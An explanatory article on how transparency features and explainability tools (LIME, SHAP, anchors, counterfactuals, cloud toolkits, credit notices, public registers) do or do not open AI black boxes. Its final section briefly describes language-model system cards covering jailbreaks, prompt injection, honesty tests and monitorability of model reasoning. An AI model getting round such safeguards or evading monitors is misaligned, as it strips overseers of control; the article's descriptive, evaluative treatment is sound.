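# Transparency features and explainability tools in deployed AI systems, and how far they open black boxes to scrutiny

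## What counts as opening a black box, and how the main explanation tools work

Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or bail. Many of these systems are black boxes, meaning people can see the outputs but not how the system arrives at them. Developers have responded with features meant to open their systems to inspection. Some give reasons for a decision, or a score for each input. Others document how the developer built and tested the model, display a model's written reasoning, or keep a log of its actions. A research field called explainable AI (XAI) supplies the methods behind many of these features. How much any of them can achieve depends on why the system is a black box.

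### Secrecy and complexity

A system can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is so complicated that even its designers, with full access, cannot trace an output back to a reason. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished these two conditions in 2019. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a paper on machine learning in astronomy, repeats the distinction with the example of a tool that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The tool is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how it works, but its documentation indicates that it is simple enough to follow, so publishing it would open the black box.

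Publication would explain much less about the decisions of a neural network, a model made of many simple units joined by numerical weights that training adjusts. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a very small one, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. A student could read all 941 weights and still not know why their predicted grade was low. The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) also counted technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, so an engineer may understand published code that a borrower affected by it cannot.

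Organisations that want to avoid scrutiny benefit when people confuse these conditions. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, call secrecy by choice "deliberate opacity". Its defenders usually cite trade secrets or the risk of gaming, where people who know the rule adjust their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, treat the deciding organisation as an agent of the public with its own interests, and conclude that nobody should take these defences at face value. They are nearly as sceptical of complexity as an excuse, pointing out that the organisation chose the algorithm and that a more readable one often performs almost as well. Even when nobody can follow the computation, the organisation can still publish the characteristics of its training data, the system's objective, and its error rates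 for different groups.

The last of these three points seems the strongest, since it holds for any model. The point about performance applies less widely. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no known version that is readable by design.

### Disclosure, glass boxes and explanations after the fact

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, including that it is in use, what data went into it, how its developer designed and tested it, and what its limits are. For example, a developer may publish a system card that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Even a complete and honest system card may not explain why the system refused a particular person, because it describes the system as a whole rather than individual decisions. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular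 output or how it behaves in general. Researchers call an explanation local when it covers a single output.

Usage varies, which causes confusion. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reserves the word "transparency" for an understanding of the mechanism itself. Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time, and "decomposable" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.

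A glass-box model is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists as examples decision trees with limited depth and short formulas that a program finds by searching through mathematical expressions. Lipton notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, partly because people can interpret it.

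A model built from simple parts can still be hard to understand. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A readable weight may also mislead, because it describes the model and possibly reveals nothing about the thing being modelled. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

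A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model without changing it. The model stays as complicated as before, but the reader gets something smaller to examine in its place. Lipton compares this to the way people give reasons for their decisions, although nobody can read the mechanism in their brains. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer glass boxes where they are feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are the only tools available for many modern models. They also count a language model's chain of thought, the stated reasoning it writes before or beside its answer, among these methods, although the model generates this text in the same way as the answer and no separate procedure derives it from the computation.

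### Who needs to see inside

What counts as opening a black box depends on who needs to see inside. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a division of interested parties into developers, deployers, users, affected people and regulators. Outside auditors can reasonably be grouped with regulators. Each group would want to know quite different things about a bank's credit model.

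Developers use explanations to look for faults in their models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical model trained on data that included a patient identification number, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis. Because the test data also contained the number, accuracy figures could not reveal the problem, but an explanation with "patient ID" near the top of its list would have.

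The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people, here the bank, which may have bought the model from someone else. Its questions are more commercial, such as whether the system can inform employees' decisions and whether it reduces costs (*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2023).

The user is someone like a loan officer who sees the system's score. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes operators who watch a system and can stop it from those who must approve each output before it takes effect. Both need to know when to overrule the system. The danger is overreliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

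Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the applicant understand why the decision was made, give them grounds to contest it, and give them some idea of what to change next time. The second aim is the hardest to meet, because contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, and a reason the applicant cannot check does little to help with that.

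Auditors and regulators need more formal explanations than anyone else, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. They also need evidence from many cases, since checking whether a bank treats two groups differently means examining thousands of decisions. Wachter and colleagues, who have reason to promote explanations of individual decisions, concede that large-scale statistical analysis is probably better for finding systematic bias. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators use error rates as a trigger, so that a strong disparity between groups or a lopsided pattern of mistakes would oblige the organisation to justify itself or disclose more.

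A feature that serves one party may be useless to another. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers often designed XAI algorithms mainly for model developers and other researchers, and it is unclear whether the same output suits a loan officer or an applicant.

The parties also differ in access. Query access only lets a person send inputs and read outputs, while internal access lets them examine the weights, the activations (the intermediate values inside a network) or the training data. The applicant usually has neither, and sees only one output for one input.

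### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model scores each application between 0 and 1, and the bank approves those that score 0.50 or more. The model uses two inputs, yearly income and length of credit history, and applicants are divided evenly among eight combinations of the two.

| Credit history | £20,000 | £30,000 | £45,000 | £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
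| Long | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

One applicant, who earns £20,000 and has a short history, scores 0.20 and is refused. This model is a glass box with only eight cells, so a reader can check any explanation against it. A real credit model has too many inputs for such a table. The tools below do not need one, and most of them only submit altered applications and record the scores.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, is based on the idea that a complicated model may be roughly linear close to a single case. It first rewrites the case as a set of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch is the presence of a word; for a picture, it is a patch of similar pixels, visible or greyed out. LIME then makes many variations of the case by turning off random selections of switches, sends each variation to the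 model, and records the score. It weights each variation by its closeness to the original, usually with exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. Finally, it picks at most K switches, fits a linear formula to the scores by weighted least squares, and gives the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

In the loan example, a feature is "on" when it keeps the applicant's own value and "off" when it takes a value drawn at random from the bank's applicants. Over many variations, the model's scores average 0.20 with both features on, 0.40 with only low income on, 0.50 with only short history on, and 0.60 with both off. If all four situations carry equal weight, the fitted line gives income a coefficient of −0.25 and history −0.15. If the tool's kernel setting is narrowed until the variations with both features off hardly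 count, the coefficients become −0.30 and −0.20, even though the bank's model hasn't changed.

The explanation also depends partly on chance, because the variations are random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The choice of switches matters too, since the explanation can only include what the switches can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, switches that show or hide patches of the image cannot reveal that the label depends on the sepia tone.

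**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and several other methods produce explanations of one shape: a base value plus a score for each input. Methods of this kind are feature attributions. Lundberg and Lee then asked which scores would satisfy some reasonable demands. The base value and the scores should add up exactly to the model's output. A missing input should get zero. And if somebody alters the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score should not fall. Only one set of scores meets all these demands, the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For input i among d inputs, the score is

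φᵢ = Σ ( |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(J with i added) − v(J) )

where the sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out i, and |J| is the number of inputs in J. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of J come before i. In words: add the inputs one at a time, note how much the average score moves when i joins, and take the mean over every order in which the inputs could have joined.

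To compute v(J), the program holds the inputs in J at the applicant's values, fills in the others with values from a set of background cases, runs the model on these composite applications, and averages the scores. Averaging out an input therefore means letting it vary over other people's values, not setting it to zero or deleting it from the model.

With nothing fixed, the average of all eight cells in the table is 0.60. Fixing only the low income leaves the first column, 0.20 and 0.60, which averages 0.40. Fixing only the short history leaves the top row, which averages 0.50. Fixing both leaves the applicant's own score of 0.20. If income is fixed first, the score moves from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of −0.20. If it is fixed second, the score moves from 0.50 to 0.20, a change of −0.30. The mean change for income is therefore −0.25. For history, the changes are −0.10 and −0.20, with a mean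 of −0.15. The two means add up to −0.40, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.20 and the overall average of 0.60.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a separate average for every possible set of inputs, which means four averages for two inputs and more than a billion for thirty. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with the same regression as LIME, but replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with a formula that recovers the Shapley values.

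A subtler choice is which background cases to average over. Lundberg and Lee define the average over cases that share the fixed values, then allow a simplification that treats the inputs as independent and draws the remaining values from all cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes this second version as the widely used one. The two versions agree in the invented bank because applicants are spread evenly across the cells. Among real borrowers, age and credit history are related, so drawing from all cases can produce a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of repayments. The model scores this impossible person, and the result goes into the average.

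**Gradients and heat maps.** A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, that show how fast the model's score would change in a particular case if that input changed by a tiny amount. When the input is a picture, software can display the size of each pixel's slope as brightness, which produces a heat map, or saliency map. Calculating slopes exactly requires working backwards through the network's layers, so these methods normally need internal access. Someone with only query access can approximate the slopes by changing each input slightly and comparing scores.

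A slope holds only at one point. If a smooth version of the bank's model had a slope of 0.01 for each extra £1,000 at the applicant's income, extending that slope would suggest that the applicant needs another £30,000 to reach 0.50. But the score might jump just beyond £21,000, or level off before reaching 0.50. Raw slopes of large networks also tend to be noisy, and some variants are designed to reduce the noise. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over slightly disturbed copies of the input. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one and multiplies by the distance travelled. DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee place in the same family as SHAP, also compares each input with a reference value, and they note that the user chooses this value. The choice of reference can determine the explanation. With an all-black reference image, integrated gradients gives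 every black pixel a score of zero, whatever part it played in the prediction.

**Anchors.** A reader cannot tell which other cases a LIME explanation applies to. In one film review, the word "not" might push a model towards "positive" because it stands before "bad". A reader who expects the same effect in a review containing "not good" will be wrong. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), by the inventors of LIME, therefore proposes explaining a prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor, whose conditions show where the explanation applies. The case being explained satisfies the rule, and other cases that satisfy it almost always get the same output. An anchor's precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get that output, and its coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies.

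The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, the program generates cases that satisfy it, queries the model, and estimates the rule's precision, using most of its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It keeps the best few and extends them at the next step. Among the rules that meet the precision threshold, it returns the one with the widest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold at 95 per cent in their experiments and kept ten candidates at each step.

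For the refused applicant, "income is £20,000" has a precision of only 50 per cent, since the bank approves people on that income who have a long history. "Short history" does worse, at 25 per cent. The two conditions together reach 100 per cent, but the rule covers one applicant in eight. A wider rule came from real lending data, where a FICO credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Rules get long close to the boundary between two outcomes. One prediction in an income data set, which the model made with a probability of 0.57, needed a rule with nine conditions. A reader learns from such a rule mainly that the case was close.

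**Counterfactual search.** A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person refused a loan on £30,000 a year who would have received an offer on £45,000. They find such statements by turning the training procedure round. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant, looking for an altered case x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

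λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered case x′, y′ is the desired score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered case and the real case x. The program gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to y′. Starting again from different random points may produce several altered cases, and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set will often help a person more than the single nearest one.

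In the loan example, the model returns 0.55 for the same application with an income of £30,000. This is a counterfactual, because it shows that the bank would have approved the application if only the income had been different. Keeping the original income and lengthening the history also leads to approval, with a score of 0.60. Which of the two changes is "nearer" depends entirely on how the distance function compares pounds with years.

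The SHAP scores could not have supplied this answer. Adding back income's −0.25 gives 0.45, which wrongly suggests that no change of income would have been enough. No other calculation from the scores would be reliable either, because different models can produce the same scores. If the top row of the table were 0.20, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.75, it would still average 0.50, all four averages would be unchanged, and SHAP would again return −0.25 and −0.15. But this second model would give an applicant on £30,000 with a short history a score of 0.40 and refuse them, whereas the first model would accept them.

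A poorly chosen distance function can produce unrealistic counterfactuals, as the small law-school network shows. When Wachter and colleagues measured distance by plain squared differences and held race to its two permitted values, the search found that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an average of 8.4 to reach the target score. Grades run over a much narrower range than exam marks, so a huge change in grades counted as a small distance. After they rescaled each input by its spread, the suggested average was 2.9, with most of the change now in the exam mark. Several of the counterfactuals also changed a black student's race to white, which is evidence that the predictions for those students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged does not show that the input was irrelevant. The advice to earn £30,000, for example, leaves credit history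 unchanged, although that history contributed to the rejection.

The tools also ask different things of whoever runs them.

| Tool | What it needs besides the case | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Query access | The on/off switches and what "off" means; number of variations; distance and kernel width; maximum length of the explanation |
| SHAP | Query access; background cases | Which background cases; how to draw the averaged-out inputs; how many sets to sample |
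| Gradients and heat maps | Usually internal access | Which output to follow; a reference input or a noise level, depending on the variant |
| Anchors | Query access; a source of realistic variations | Precision threshold; how to generate variations; number of candidate rules; tolerance for error |
| Counterfactual search | Query access; slopes make it faster | Target score; distance function; which inputs may change and within what range; how many answers to show |

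In a deployed system, the person making these choices usually works for the party under scrutiny, either the developer or the deployer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Complete agreement is usually unattainable because it would require a full description of the model, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, which means the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. They separately require that a person be able to understand the explanation, and an explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that faithfulness is necessary but not enough, since a correct explanation may still be too coarse to be very informative.

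A plausible explanation, by contrast, fits what its reader already believes about loans, diseases or film reviews, so the reader can judge its plausibility without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant in a letter that their income is too low for a loan. This sounds sensible, and most loan officers would accept it. But the table shows that it is false, because the same bank approves people on £20,000 who have a long credit history. The applicant cannot tell, because they cannot see the table.

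The tools' procedures do not close this gap by themselves. Each tool replaces the model with something simpler (a line, a handful of scores or a rule) and returns an answer even where that replacement fits badly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply near the case being explained, there may be no faithful straight line. LIME will still print coefficients, and the poor fit can go unnoticed unless someone checks it. Günther and colleagues have since proved that, for sufficiently complex models, even correctly computed explanations of several common types give no information about how the model treats other cases. Lipton had raised the practical worry in 2016, when European lawmakers were proposing a right to explanation, asking how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

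A faithful explanation may look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out messages correctly. For one prediction, LIME picked out words including "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" came from the message headers, and 99 per cent of the training messages that contained it belonged to the atheism group. A list of theological terms would have convinced more readers, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

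## Records of deployed decision systems: which explanation features are built in

The researchers who found that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" had access to the messages, the model and the explanation tool. People subject to a deployed system's decisions usually get only a letter, a small menu beside an advert, or nothing. What they get depends on a series of steps that begins before anyone runs an explanation tool.

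### From stored input to appeal

The invented loan applicant earns £20,000, has a short credit history, and scored 0.20 when the bank required 0.50. To explain that refusal, the bank must keep a copy of the application as the model received it and a record of which version of the model scored it. It then runs an explainer such as SHAP on that application and model version, turns the resulting numbers into plain-language reasons, shows them to someone, and gives that person a way to appeal.

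Leaving out any step weakens the rest. Suppose the applicant earns £30,000 but a clerk typed £20,000, and the model would have approved them at the correct figure. If the bank kept no copy of the input, the applicant cannot prove the error. If the bank did not record the model version, an auditor who reruns the case a year later may be explaining a different model. Without an explainer, the bank has only a score to report, unless its model is a glass box. Without translation into plain language, the applicant receives "income: −0.25", and a hasty translation may give them the false reason "income too low". Reasons shown only to an analyst don't help the applicant. Without an appeal process, an applicant who discovers a mistake may still not get the loan.

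### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant an adverse-action notice, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*), so a reason can be as short as "limited credit experience".

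A lender that uses a traditional points scorecard can easily find the reasons for a decision. An analyst divides each characteristic into categories and gives each category a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among past defaulters to its share among people who repaid. If 30 per cent of defaulters but only 10 per cent of the others had nearly exhausted their card limits, that category's weight is ln 3, or about 1.10. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the characteristic's coefficient from a logistic regression and rescales the result into points. The lender compares the applicant's points for each characteristic with a benchmark and reports the characteristics with the largest shortfalls.

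The official commentary on Regulation B describes more than one benchmark, including applicants at or slightly above the passing score and applicants in general. An invented scorecard shows how they can differ.

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 10 | 40 | 28 |
| Late payments | 25 | 45 | 48 |
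| Age of oldest account | 15 | 20 | 22 |

This applicant lost the most points on card use (30), followed by late payments (20), when compared with people who narrowly passed. When the comparison is with all applicants, late payments come first, with 23 points to 18 for card use. Both rankings are accurate, and the applicant may never learn which comparison the lender used.

Lenders that use gradient-boosted trees have no such points. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and the same level of card use can count for more or less depending on the rest of the record. One way to find reasons is to calculate Shapley values using a single successful applicant as the background for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov sort the credit record into six groups of related fields, so each comparison takes 64 runs of the model. They then average the results over 50 applicants who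 only just passed.

The answer depends on who is used for comparison. In the loan example, comparing the refused applicant with someone who has the same short history but earns £30,000 attributes the whole 0.35 gap to income. Comparing them with someone who also earns £20,000 but has a long history attributes the whole 0.40 gap to history. Both comparison people scored only slightly above the pass mark.

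Sudjianto and Burakov observed a similar reversal in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of their revolving credit, mainly card limits. Delinquency was the leading reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The leading reason became revolving credit when the comparison was limited to narrowly passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27 per cent of their limits on average. A high score for the revolving-credit group still does not determine whether the lender's letter should mention a high balance or a low limit.

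Shapley values also divide joint effects in a way that can hide the most useful reason. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure of this type that a US bank had proposed, and constructed a counterexample. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, both independently. The calculation splits the 4 evenly, assigning 2 each to history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the card-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

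Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its ranking by the purposes of the notice, which they say include helping applicants find errors. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets consumers dispute wrong entries with the credit bureau that holds them, but an adverse-action notice carries no right to make the lender reconsider.

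The notice also leaves out whether a factor is good evidence of default. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that card use may add little information once the lender knows the payment history, even when the model attributes a large part of the score gap to card use.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complicated algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick a box on the agency's sample form when no box matches the real reason. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty to give specific reasons survived because it rests on the statute and Regulation B. The agency issued a new final rule on Regulation B in April 2026, and Shanklin and colleagues,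 writing later that year, still treat accurate reasons as a legal requirement. A 2022 legal commentary on JD Supra noted that lenders still have this duty when they buy the model from a vendor.

### Cloud toolkits

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each built an explainer into the cloud services that customers use to train and run models, so organisations need not write their own.

| Product | What it computes | Default or suggested settings | Status |
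|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | SHAP scores, plots of each input's average effect, bias measures | Baseline from clustering the customer's data; 2,048 sampled sets plus two per input, or every set if fewer | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026 |
| Google Vertex Explainable AI | Shapley estimates, integrated gradients, image regions, similar training examples | Baseline of all zeros; 25 orderings or 50 gradient steps | No new features since 16 March 2026; shutdown due 16 March 2027 |
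| Microsoft Responsible AI dashboard | SHAP scores from a substitute model, counterfactuals, error analysis, fairness measures | 10 counterfactuals per case; at most 5,000 cases | Available |

Amazon's default sample covers every set of inputs for some models and very few for others. According to *Synthetic dataset* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a model with 10 inputs gets all 1,022 sets the calculation needs. A model with 20 inputs gets 2,088, out of more than a million. Customers who want an explanation alongside each live prediction also face a time limit, and AWS suggests reducing the sample or the baseline if the calculation runs too long.

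AWS calls SHAP's background cases the baseline. Its *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* suggests that customers may set demographic attributes in the baseline to the applicant's own values, to concentrate on other features. An attribute set this way, such as sex or age, gets a score of exactly zero, because swapping the baseline value for the applicant's changes nothing. Even if the model relied heavily on that attribute, the explanation would not show it.

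Google Cloud's default baseline is stranger for a credit model, because it sets every input to zero when the customer doesn't specify a baseline. For an image model, that produces a black picture. For a lender, it produces an imaginary applicant with no income and no credit history, who resembles neither of the Regulation B benchmarks. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends choosing a meaningful baseline, such as the median, but customers can skip this step. The service can also retrieve the training examples most similar to a case. For example, if a model mistakes a bird's silhouette for a plane and the retrieved examples are all silhouettes of planes, the developer learns that the training data needs more silhouettes of birds.

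According to Microsoft, its dashboard trains a second model, made of boosted trees, to imitate the customer's model, and applies SHAP to the copy instead of the original. The explanation is therefore only as faithful as the copy, which may match the original on most applicants but differ on one who complains. The counterfactual tool does query the customer's model, and Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python* describes settings that let the customer choose which features may vary.

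All three products mainly serve people inside the organisation. AWS's *Model Explainability* lists modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders" as users, although it also calls transparency critical to consumers and regulators. Microsoft lists data scientists, product managers, risk officers and professionals who review models with auditors. Its dashboard can export a PDF scorecard, which customers may attach to compliance reports or show colleagues to win their approval. An auditor who receives only the scorecard sees what the deployer chose to include, with at most ten features. An applicant sees nothing unless the deployer builds a way to show them the explanation. Even then, the scores would not establish whether the applicant was treated fairly. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* cautions that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair, unbiased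 or sound.

Two of the three companies are now moving away from these products. In AWS's *Clarify availability change*, Amazon directs customers to SHAP, the open-source library on which it built Clarify, and Google Cloud likewise suggests SHAP and LIME. The methods remain free to use, but deployers will have to do more of the work themselves, including choosing a baseline and storing results. Microsoft keeps its dashboard but has removed a simpler feature, the explanation charts for automatically built models. When Smith (2025) asked about the missing charts in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, a Microsoft moderator replied that the company had retired them and recommended the dashboard, although the dashboard's documentation lists automatically built models as unsupported.

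### Adverts and feeds

Advertising platforms show explanations to the people affected. Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice in 2014. The advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's models then select which members of it see the advert. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) describes a section of the notice that covers the advertiser's choices, such as interests, location or a customer list. In 2023 Facebook added a section on the user's past activity. This section is produced by machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the adverts, so the user gets a model-generated explanation of another model's decision and has no way to check it.

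*Why am I Still Seeing This* audited the notices on adverts about parenting and body weight, on the premise that a fully transparent notice would list every choice by the advertiser that led to the user seeing the advert. Most notices on local adverts did not mention location. The notices also did not explain why users still saw adverts on topics they had asked to see less of.

Users might not want a complete notice. In interviews for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), Facebook users said they wanted concise, non-technical explanations, and they were more concerned when a recommendation was unexpected or unfamiliar. A short notice can meet that wish but omit the reason that mattered, and the user cannot detect the omission.

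In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Anyone can read this description, but it does not explain to a user why a particular post came first. The duty is more specific for adverts. Platforms must give the main parameters that determined who would see each advert and, where possible, explain how to change them. Platforms still have considerable room to decide which parameters count as "main".

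### Clinical software and public registers

Disclosure rules in American hospitals are aimed more at clinicians than at patients. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so transparency to clinicians helps determine whether the FDA examines a product at all. The FDA issued revised guidance on the exemption in January 2026.

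A separate federal rule covers software for patient records. Since January 2025, developers seeking certification have had to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, its training data and how well it performed in testing. Doctors can look up these facts, but they don't include the reasons for an individual patient's risk score. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing this requirement.

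Public registers reach a wider audience but give even less detail about individual cases. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template on which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and anyone can read the completed records online. Publication was voluntary at first, and few bodies took part. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, which leaves only six from more than two years of voluntary use. By spring 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

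The rise is good evidence that compulsion works better than encouragement, but it does not show what share of tools the register covers. The government met a target of publishing records for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. That target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and relied on departments to find their own tools. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the scope includes only tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold information that could endanger safety, prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. Someone who finds no record of a tool therefore cannot tell whether it is exempt, out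 of scope, overlooked or not in use.

In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, as it reports in *Working in the open*. Someone refused a benefit needs to know whether officials used the tool in their case, what data it received and what it produced. Those details have to come from the department's own case file.

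## Records of language models: documentation, visible reasoning, citations and logs

An entry in the British register of algorithmic tools is a completed form, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages on a single language model. Developers of large language models publish documents like this with their major releases. Their products can also show users information that a rejected loan applicant rarely sees, such as the model's written reasoning, links to sources and a list of the actions it took.

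### From model cards to system cards

Two earlier proposals shaped these documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing what it contains, how its makers collected it and which uses suit it. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short statement of a model's intended uses and measured performance, including its performance for different groups of people. Both formats work best for a model with one task. For example, a hospital buying a diagnostic classifier could check the card to see whether the developer had tested it on patients like its own. A general-purpose language model has many uses, and its system card mostly describes what could go wrong.

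The GPT-6 Astra card has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), health advice, false statements and alignment. Alignment here means whether the model keeps to its developer's restrictions and is honest with users. One honesty test gives the model a broken search tool. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research contributed outside tests. About 27 pages cover monitorability, or how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing, often by reading its stated reasoning. The chapter on the model's data and training is about one page long.

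Much of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For biology, OpenAI separates its tests for "High" capability from those for "Critical" capability. The card's change log lets readers follow later corrections.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. A customer reading a safety result therefore has to check which product it applies to. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the newer card's sections on biological threats, hacking, agents,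 influence campaigns and the model's own welfare, as well as a report on the model's capabilities by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Having reviewed many earlier cards, Mowshowitz concentrates on what is new.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what developers of foundation models do not disclose. Foundation models are large models on which other products are built or adapted. The index scores each developer on 100 indicators worth one point each. This third and latest edition, published in December 2025, covers 13 companies.

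Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, its risks and the terms of its release. The other 36 cover what happens after release, including how many people use the model, how the developer enforces its rules and whether users can see the reasoning text.

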